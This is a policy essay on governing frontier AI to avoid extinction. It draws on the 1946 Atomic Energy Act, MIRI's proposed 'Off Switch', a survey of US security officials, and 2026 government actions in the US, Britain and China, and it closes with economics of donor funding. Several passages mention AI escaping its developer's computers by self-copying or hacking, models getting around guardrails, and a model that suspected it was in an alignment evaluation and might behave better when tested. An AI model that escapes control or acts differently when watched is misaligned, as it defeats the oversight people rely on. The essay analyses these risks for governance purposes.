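The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five full-time members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. In January 1947 the AEC took over the Army's plants, laboratories and staff. It owned all the fissionable material in the country, and nobody else could own a plant able to make enough of it for a bomb.

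The armed forces kept considerable influence. A serving or retired officer had to run the weapons division, and the AEC had to consult the Military Liaison Committee on anything the committee considered military, including how bombs were made and stored. If the officers objected to a decision, they could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president for a final decision. The military could not overrule the commissioners on its own. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) reported that, at the handover, it arranged for work that was "essentially military in character" to stay under military jurisdiction.

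Under Truman, the AEC had physical control of almost all the bombs because officials feared that the military might use them too soon. From Eisenhower onwards, the military held nearly all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but it still needed presidential authority to use one.

Congress also kept the Army's secrecy, continuing what *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* calls the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" on information. Anything about nuclear weapon design was secret from the moment someone thought of it, unless an official decided otherwise. Secrecy had already misled Congress when it passed the Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with Britain. The senators had never seen the wartime agreement Roosevelt and Churchill had signed on sharing such information. McMahon told Churchill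 in 1952 that if they had, there would have been no McMahon Act. By then Britain was building its own bomb, partly out of resentment at the Act.

This history gives mixed support to Leicht's claim about irreversibility. Congress took the atomic plants from the Army less than a year and a half after Hiroshima, which shows that a legislature can take a technology away from the military. But Congress either found the habits of secrecy much harder to remove or did not want to remove them.

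Civilian control did not bring restraint either. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), hoped for a fairly open and peaceful programme, but Wellerstein thinks he did almost the opposite. The AEC went on to build the hydrogen bomb. This history weakens the argument that civilians should run AI because they would go slowly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

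*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere in the economy. AI software is also harder to detect, and private companies do much more of the research. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, while the danger of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima.

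Ownership may be the most important difference between atomic energy and frontier AI. In 1946 the government already owned the atomic programme, and Congress only had to decide which officials would control it. To own frontier AI, the American government would have to buy or seize it, and the Constitution requires compensation for property it seizes. Anthropic alone went public at a valuation well above a year of American military spending.

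A copy of the 1946 Act would also shut down a large commercial industry. The Act restricted private nuclear power so tightly that Congress had to rewrite it in 1954. AI companies already sell their models to the public, and businesses have built products on them.

AI has no equivalent of plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission could control atomic weapons by owning the fissile material they need. Many researchers think advanced chips are the nearest substitute, because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. But controls on chips would leave gaps that controls on plutonium did not, because the same chips run harmless programs and a thief who copies a model's weights does not need the chips that trained it.

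Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, because even finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. On that view, civilians could leave out the 1946 Act's state monopoly but copy its division of power between a public commission and military advisers who can appeal to an elected president.

### Regulators, institutes and laws

If AI companies stayed in private hands, the closest equivalent of the AEC would be a licensing regulator. A company would need the regulator's permission before training or releasing a model above a certain size or level of ability. It would have to hand over its test results and let inspectors in, and the regulator could refuse permission or attach conditions. The AEC similarly required a licence to sell significant quantities of uranium ore.

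The regulator would have to choose what triggers its rules, and should probably rely on both the computing power used to train a model and the model's abilities. Computing power is easy to measure, but a small model trained with a clever method might be dangerous and escape notice. Abilities indicate danger more directly, but measuring them takes good tests, and the company may already have built the dangerous model by the time anyone runs them.

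Safety institutes already test AI models, but Britain's institute cannot forbid a company from releasing one. Giving an existing institute that power would be quicker than starting a new agency, but companies that now share models voluntarily might become less forthcoming.

Legislatures can also regulate developers without requiring them to get permission in advance. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act borrows more from product safety law than from nuclear history. Laws like these suit harms that people can notice and correct. A court can fine a company for a biased product or order it to pay an injured customer, but no court could do this after an extinction. A rule meant to prevent extinction has to stop the company before it acts, which is the best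 argument for licensing.

One country's rules would not bind developers elsewhere. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has proposed "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential AI inputs to countries that stayed out. The excluded countries might well see this as a rich nations' club, a complaint critics also make about nuclear treaties.

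### An off switch for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a global agreement. Its research plan, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists about 400 questions. Barnett and Scher believe that superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone. They want a "Halt", a worldwide ban on developing or using the most advanced AI until scientists have good grounds for thinking it safe to continue, which could take decades.

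They know that most governments do not agree, so they ask first for an "Off Switch", meaning the equipment, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are and monitor how their owners use them. They would also need to keep model weights and research secrets from spreading, since a model that anyone can download is very hard to recall, and decide in advance who can order a shutdown. The switch could allow anything from a brief pause in one kind of work to a complete ban.

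Barnett and Scher imagine up to three stages if governments used it. The first would deal with any emergency, such as an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. The second would be a pause of months or years to give governments time to design something more durable. The third would be a moratorium lasting years or longer.

They compare this plan with three other futures: an American national project that races for control of AI, a "light-touch" world much like 2025, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects, as in MAIM. The table shows how dangerous they rate each one. "Lock-in" means that something harmful, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

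| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who were already convinced that a halt is necessary. The ratings are based on the assumption that governments manage to build the switch, and they give little indication of how likely that is. Even so, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in as medium under their own plan. A body that could shut down AI everywhere would be very powerful, and they list keeping it out of the wrong hands among the unsolved problems.

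They cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaty that bans biological weapons. They concede that AI is a harder case, because it will probably be extremely useful long before anyone needs to stop developing it. The biological weapons treaty is also a worrying example because it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

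### Why a treaty would still need spies

The 1946 negotiations over atomic weapons ran into the same difficulty. In March a team under Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority control the world's uranium and inspect every plant that used much of it. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN in June, adding that countries caught cheating would be punished and that no country could veto the punishment. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had shown that it was not building any. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that the United States disarm first and that each state police itself.

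Neither side accepted the other's plan, and the first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Day. Wellerstein thinks later experience with nuclear treaties has shown that Baruch was right to insist on settling inspection and punishment early. But Boudreaux and colleagues conclude, in a study Hatz summarises, that the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Chinese leaders could see an AI treaty the same way if the United States proposed it while well ahead.

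A treaty to halt AI would face the same problem of cheating. Civilian inspectors can count the chips in a data centre that a government has declared, but finding a hidden one would take satellite photographs, intercepted messages or an informer, and intelligence agencies specialise in all three. If a government refused to shut down an illegal project, the other members could impose sanctions, but they might eventually have to choose between using force and letting it continue. Barnett and Scher appeal partly to the "US National Security community", and they suggest the UN Security Council as one body that could hold the switch.

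Security agencies could do this work without being in charge. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends civilian inspectors to nuclear sites and also receives intelligence from its member states. An AI treaty could work similarly, with spies supplying evidence, a civilian body judging whether someone had broken the rules, and elected leaders deciding how to respond. Under MAIM, by contrast, each government would judge its rival alone and send its own saboteurs. The weakness of the civilian version is that the inspectors might depend on evidence they could not check or publish.

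### Too slow, too small and too close to industry?

A regulator that consults the public for months would be useless in a crisis that left only days to decide, like the one Aschenbrenner imagined. The atomic precedent is not very reassuring, because Congress took ten months from the first bill to pass a law, and the AEC needed another five to take over, at a time when no other country had the bomb.

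Civilian bodies for AI are also short of staff. The AEC inherited the plants and scientists of the Manhattan Project, whereas CAISI, the American safety institute, has a very small budget. Officials who become good at testing advanced models can earn far more at the companies that make them.

An official's future employer may influence her judgement, and so can her agency's mission. Congress told the AEC to promote atomic energy as well as to control it. By the 1960s, a growing number of critics said that its safety rules, including those on radiation, were too weak. CAISI is exposed to the same conflict because its parent agency also aims to promote American AI.

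Supporters of civilian authority can reasonably answer concerns about staffing by pointing out that CAISI's size is a political choice. Ten times its budget would be about one ten-thousandth of American military spending. CAISI could also borrow specialists from the security agencies, much as the AEC put a military officer in charge of its weapons division.

Legislatures are slow to write rules, but they can decide in advance who may act in an emergency, which partly answers the concern that civilian government is too slow. An aviation regulator can ground a type of aircraft without waiting for a new law, and an AI regulator could have a similar power to stop a training run. It would still need to recognise the emergency, and Barnett and Scher treat when to order a halt as an open problem, because false alarms would be expensive and a late decision could be fatal.

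Industry can capture military institutions too. Leicht points out that enough Pentagon contracts can make a company financially secure for good, and secrecy would make such a relationship harder for outsiders to notice. Congress eventually dealt with the AEC's conflict of interest in 1975 by abolishing the agency and giving safety regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That took 28 years, longer than many people who fear superintelligence think remains. With AI, Congress could separate promotion from regulation at the start.

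## What security officials believe and what governments have done

For years, researchers surveyed AI experts and the general public about the risk of extinction from AI but hardly ever asked people who work in national security. As a result, there was little evidence about whether security officials would take the risk seriously, as people who want the armed forces to lead on it usually assume, or had looked into it and found nothing, as people who doubt the danger often assume.

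### A survey of 111 insiders

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit think tank, published a survey of security officials in September 2026. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people and received answers from 111 between 30 April and 15 July. Eighty-seven percent of respondents had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department. Some were retired generals or former under secretaries, and others were still in office. IST offered $150 for answering the questionnaire, which had more than 70 questions and took up to 50 minutes.

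| What IST asked | What respondents answered |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent; most gave a lower figure |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1 percent |
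| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35 percent said below 1 percent, 26 percent said 5 percent or more, and 24 percent were too unsure to name a figure |

These insiders think humans may well lose control of AI, but few of them expect that to kill everyone. Their median guess for AI that matches people in every field was 2032, with superintelligence about five years later, although twenty of them thought superintelligence would never arrive.

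The wording may partly explain the 33 percent figure. "Outside human control" could mean one AI agent running without oversight for a weekend, or every advanced system on Earth operating with no way to regain control. Someone who had the first meaning in mind could reasonably have answered close to 100 percent, which would help explain why the answers varied so widely. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying at its launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the median answer of one in three does not support that.

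IST also highlighted that 61 percent of those who gave figures for both the risk of catastrophe and the most they would accept put the risk at or above their own limit. Only 56 people gave both figures, so the 61 percent is about 34 people. About 25 of them placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, and about nine chose the same range for both. Those nine may not belong in the total, because someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent and would accept 4 percent could choose the same range twice. A safer reading is that about 25 people thought the risk was too high, about 22 thought it was acceptable, and the views of about nine are unclear. The survey's foreword, by IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general, overstates the result by describing the 61 percent as a majority of respondents.

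When respondents ranked threats to the United States, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Thirty-nine percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, the option closest to loss of control. The group was rather worried about AI, but its greater focus on adversaries is unsurprising given that its members have spent their careers studying them.

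Respondents were pessimistic about their own institutions. Fifty-nine percent named slow response as one of the biggest gaps in America's defences against AI threats, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." They split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI. In written comments, some said that no framework existed for acting on such a sign. Others said that the government could not test AI models for itself and had to trust the companies selling them. Several preferred sharing information with companies to a new Manhattan Project, which they feared would make the government more dependent on a few firms. Proposals to put security agencies in charge of AI face the difficulty that people from those agencies doubt they are ready.

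The sample is far from typical of security officials. IST recruited people through its professional networks and then through those people's acquaintances, and more than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who dismiss the subject would be unlikely to spend 50 minutes on a survey about it. Respondents are therefore probably more worried than their colleagues, yet most still put the probability of extinction below 1 percent. A survey taken now might find more concern, since IST stopped collecting answers six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

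The survey of Pentagon veterans' views on losing control of AI also relied on a charity's help. The Future of Life Institute supported the work, and one of its staff spoke at the launch. The institute had published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and the survey's low extinction figures do not help the case for a ban.

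### Coxon's warning and the Pentagon's reply

Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why on X. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within days. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*), so it is hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value for his own gain.

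Several researchers backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks said that senior employees of AI developers were generally more concerned than junior ones. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, the US government's AI safety institute, also saw a meaningful risk.

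Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI at a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of imagining that AI would put 40 percent of Americans out of work and then destroy humanity. He thought this led to fear of data centres and of change, and that "one well-written tweet" had brought all these fears together. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, also reports that he expected the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government to reduce the potential harms.

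Michael may be right about why people are afraid, but that has no bearing on whether AI will stay under control. The free market, like a court, punishes a company only after its product has done harm, which would be too late to prevent extinction. Cooperation between companies is a better answer, though Coxon's complaint was that they are racing instead. Michael also has reasons to resist the warning, since he has led the Pentagon's drive to adopt AI and helped lead the failed contract talks with Coxon's former employer.

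Like Michael, most respondents to IST's survey thought extinction very unlikely. They disagree with him more about lesser dangers, such as losing control of some systems, and about whether the market will address them. The Pentagon's official policy is closer to his position. In a January 2026 strategy that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, it declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

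### Testing, adoption and a forced withdrawal

Officials' actions are better evidence of their priorities than one official's remarks at a conference. The Trump administration took six main steps on advanced AI between June and December 2026.

| Date | Step | Main aim | Does it address loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Finding models that are good at hacking before their release | Only where losing control involves hacking |
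| 5 June | Memorandum NSPM-11 | Faster adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Only for the government's own systems |
| 12 June | Export-control directive to Anthropic | Holding back models with strong hacking skills | No |
| 29 September | Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies policing themselves | Possibly, depending on the standards |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Coordination and American dominance | Not as announced |
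| 3 December | Deadlines for the Accord | Safety teams, auditors and internal controls | Possibly, depending on the standards |

Less than two weeks before signing the executive order, Trump postponed a White House ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported. The version he signed shortened the government's review of new models from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

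The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process that works roughly like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, joins the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in designing classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
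2. The NSA's director decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

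Developers can refuse to take part, and the order expressly rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement.

The tests measure only hacking, so a model that hid its intentions from its makers but was an average hacker would fall below the threshold. Still, an AI would probably have to hack its way out of its developer's computers to escape, so the NSA could catch some of the systems that safety researchers fear most.

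According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded, focused on AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, while the new order is mostly about security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The paper warns that major developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find a problem. The order also reduces the role of civilian testers. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but under the new process the other agencies only have to consult it.

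Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several other departments to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also uses the vocabulary of AI safety. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that people can monitor and correct a system, and they must prioritize research on these qualities. Of the six steps, this comes closest to addressing the technical problem of keeping control of AI, but it covers only systems that the agencies use, so a company could train an uncontrollable model for its own purposes without breaking any of these rules.

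The memorandum also addresses control in the sense of who gives the orders. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, officials wanted to prevent companies from switching off or altering AI systems that troops rely on. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says that a company would need prior approval to do so. Commanders have good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise disable a weapon during a battle. But a company that discovered after delivery that its model was deceiving users would also need permission to shut it down.

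The memorandum also addresses espionage. It directs the NSA and several departments to offer AI companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres, much as Jeremie and Edouard Harris had recommended. Trump also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", but the public does not know whether it covers loss of control.

Commentators disagreed about what the June directives meant. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw both the executive order and the memorandum as a turn towards caution, prompted partly by AI models that had got around their guardrails. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) and the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) both express the opposite view of the memorandum in their titles. Klare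 is more convincing about the executive order than about the memorandum, because most of the memorandum's safeguards exist to make sure that AI works, and obeys the chain of command, when soldiers need it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal affairs site Lawfare, covers both events. Its title is fair, because Trump had disclaimed licensing ten days before the 12 June directive, and in November his administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

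With the directive, a civilian government department took a leading company's best models off the market without a new law and without seizing anything. This weakens the claim that only security agencies can act quickly. The Congressional Research Service mentions only one model, and it connects the suspension with that model's advanced hacking abilities, not with any fear that Anthropic had lost control of it.

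Blocking one company may work only temporarily. Anthropic and the administration had earlier tried to restrict access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Klare writes that experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would have them before long.

Several incidents that summer came closer to loss of control. Besides the Hugging Face hack, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and one about a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The official American responses they list were mostly requests for information. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. In July, however, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a rule on control that would bar AI from any decision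 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Few in the security world would oppose such a narrow rule, given that 96 percent of IST's respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The Accord and the spy chief

The next two American steps, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Super Intelligence Force, are about AI as a whole, because Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing technical term. The names therefore don't show that the government has accepted the argument about superintelligence and extinction.

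Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord with Trump on 29 September. They made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

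That summary is a little harsh, because the White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even a voluntary audit could reduce the danger of losing control of AI. A good auditor would check whether a company can shut down its own models and whether its staff would notice if a model was deceiving them, not just whether the company has a written policy on the subject.

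On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's new job extends well beyond intelligence to broad domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

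This is securitisation in Anton Leicht's sense, because decisions about AI have moved towards a national security official. On paper, the Force looks like what supporters of security control have asked for, but in practice it looks more like a coordinating committee than a new Manhattan Project. Trump wants it to bring together consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. It also has to reconcile what Curi (2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

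Clayton is also an unusual spy chief because he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the civilian agency that regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term. Outside auditors, internal controls and board reviews are familiar tools in financial regulation, and his task force is now applying them to AI.

The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the main goals in what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. They are also due to publish a plan by then for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师*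 (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, as are board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The order of these dates is odd, because an auditor who starts in December will not yet know the minimum standards the company must meet. The companies also hire their own auditors, as they do for financial audits. METR could not take a paid auditing contract without changing its rule against money from AI companies.

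The American measures respond mainly to hacking, foreign rivals and the armed forces' wish for better tools, so they are only weak evidence that the officials behind them believe AI could kill everyone.

### Britain's civilian testers

Britain has dealt with loss of control more directly than Trump's executive order, through its civilian AI Security Institute. The institute has continued to test both whether models behave well and whether people could use them to cause harm, even though ministers stressed AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime when they dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025.

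In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which includes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is less reassuring. The NSA's hacking tests would not reveal this problem, because they measure what a model can do when asked to hack.

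Britain's defence establishment has been more interested in using AI. The government's *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 made a shift towards autonomy and AI an immediate priority for the armed forces. It also promised a "digital targeting web", costing about £1 billion, to connect sensors and weapons. The Pentagon has much the same priorities.

Parliamentarians have worried more about controlling AI. *Proceed with Caution*, a 2023 report by a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, urged the government to lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians wanted binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, compared superintelligence with the arrival of nuclear weapons, but the regulation he wanted is a job for civilians.

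Private donors matter less in Britain than in the United States, because the British state pays for the main testing body. But the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is among the backers of ControlAI, the nonprofit that organised the parliamentarians' campaign.

### China's planners

In China the state sets the direction, and no private donor has a role like Coefficient Giving's. The country's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, from the Chinese news site ifeng. Depending on what officials put in them, the standards could cover training as well as release. That would help prevent loss of control, since a dangerous model might cause harm before its developer releases it.

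An essay that month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, was more explicit. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, as quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

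The Qiushi essay is good evidence that the party allows officials to discuss extinction as a serious possibility, because the editors do not print such claims casually. It acknowledges the danger more directly than Trump's June order or memorandum does. However, the essay does not have the force of law, and writing about global governance also serves Chinese diplomacy.

China's armed forces are buying AI for much the same reasons as America's. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. So in China, as in America, some officials worry about controlling AI while others mainly want better weapons than their rivals. China has fewer independent researchers than America to tell the government if the worried officials' safety standards are failing.

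## Whether donations can pay for enough protection

Lowering the risk of extinction from AI is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. A method for keeping superintelligence under control would protect everyone, including people who hadn't donated to the research. National defence is the textbook example of a public good, and countries pay for it with taxes. Economists who have studied donations to public goods expect them to raise some money, mostly from a few people, but not enough.

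### Why gifts fall short

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson showed that a society should keep buying more of a public good until the value of one more unit, added up across everyone who benefits, falls to the cost of that unit. People deciding separately will not reach this amount, because each looks mainly at their own share of the benefit. Samuelson summed up the result in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* as the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to reach the best level. Because he included voting, a government that taxes and spends can also get the amount wrong.

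In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson pointed out that no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a shared culture, and provide the law and order every business needs. One person's payment makes no noticeable difference to an army, and the army protects that person whether or not they pay.

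The political scientist Elinor Ostrom writes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, it is wrong about AI, since donors expect to give well over $1 billion in 2026. But Olson was writing about self-interested people in large groups, and he made an exception for a member who gains more from a public good than its total cost. That member may buy some of it alone, but will stop before buying enough.

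An example with invented numbers shows how early. Suppose that spending G billion dollars on AI safety brings society benefits worth 10 ln(1 + G) billion dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. The first billion buys the most protection and each later billion buys less. One more dollar returns 10 / (1 + G) dollars, so society does best when

10 / (1 + G) = 1, which gives G = 9.

Now take a donor who values a dollar of benefit to society at 20 cents of her own money. She stops when

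0.2 × 10 / (1 + G) = 1, which gives G = 1.

The next dollar would still bring society five dollars in benefits but would be worth only one dollar to the donor. The table also shows two other cases, and its last column is society's benefit minus the money spent.

| Who decides | Share of society's benefit they count | Spending when they stop, $ billion | What the next dollar would return | Net gain to society, $ billion |
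|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | 10 percent or less | 0 | $10 | 0 |
| The donor | 20 percent | 1 | $5 | 5.9 |
| A government whose citizens get 40 percent of the benefit | 40 percent | 3 | $2.50 | 10.9 |
| Someone who counts everyone equally | 100 percent | 9 | $1 | 14.0 |

A second donor with the same values as the first would add nothing, because total spending has already reached the point where he would stop giving. Ten such donors would still give only $1 billion in total. More money comes only from somebody who cares more about other people or is so rich that a dollar matters less to them. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in their paper *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, report a similar result by the economist James Andreoni, in whose model only the richest person gives when a great many people could.

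This fits AI safety rather well. Most of the money has come from one couple, and effective altruism asks people to count everyone equally, as in the last row of the table. Economists would expect a few rich people to provide most of the funding for almost any public good that taxes don't cover, and this pattern is not evidence that the donors are right about the danger.

The government in the third row also spends too little, because AI extinction would kill people everywhere and it counts only its own citizens. Olson expected the member of a small group with the most at stake to pay more than its share, which he called "exploitation" of the great by the small. A group of countries can fund more protection if they agree to share the cost.

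All of this depends on how much protection each additional dollar buys, and nobody knows that for AI safety. If useful research ran out after the first billion dollars, donors could fund all of it. The theory also assumes that spending reduces the danger, but some grants may have increased it.

### Does public money drive gifts away?

Suppose that, in the example above, a government also spends $400 million on AI safety. The donor can then give $600 million instead of $1 billion without changing the total. Economists call this crowding out.

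Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian proved a general version of this result in 1986, and Andreoni and Ravi Kanbur list their main findings in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007). If a government takes a fixed sum from people who give and spends it on the same public good, gifts fall by exactly as much as the government spends. Moving income from one giver to another doesn't change the total either. Faias and colleagues explain that this second result holds only among people who already give, and only if they all keep giving afterwards. Hardly any taxpayers give to AI safety, so government spending on it would rarely reduce gifts by an equal amount.

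Even perfect crowding out would be a poor reason for a government not to spend, because the most that can be lost is the donations. If the government in the example spent $9 billion, the donor would keep her $1 billion and society would still have the right amount of protection.

Many studies have measured how much government support crowds out donations, and they disagree on the size of the effect. *Government support and charitable donations* (2016), a review that combines earlier studies, found that about two-thirds of the estimates showed donations falling when government support rose, and one-third showed them rising. Each extra dollar of government support was associated with a 64-cent fall in donations in experiments and a 6-cent rise in non-experimental data.

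*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) reports a much higher figure from a study of more than 8,000 real charities. Crowding out was about 75 percent, mainly because charities that received a government grant put less effort into raising money, not because donors felt they had already paid through their taxes. Other studies find almost no crowding out. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes a British study of 5,000 charities that applied for National Lottery grants. The grants did not displace other income, and medium-sized charities that won one raised slightly more elsewhere. In Canada, according to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, people who gave directly gave more after a government grant, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the charity was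 good.

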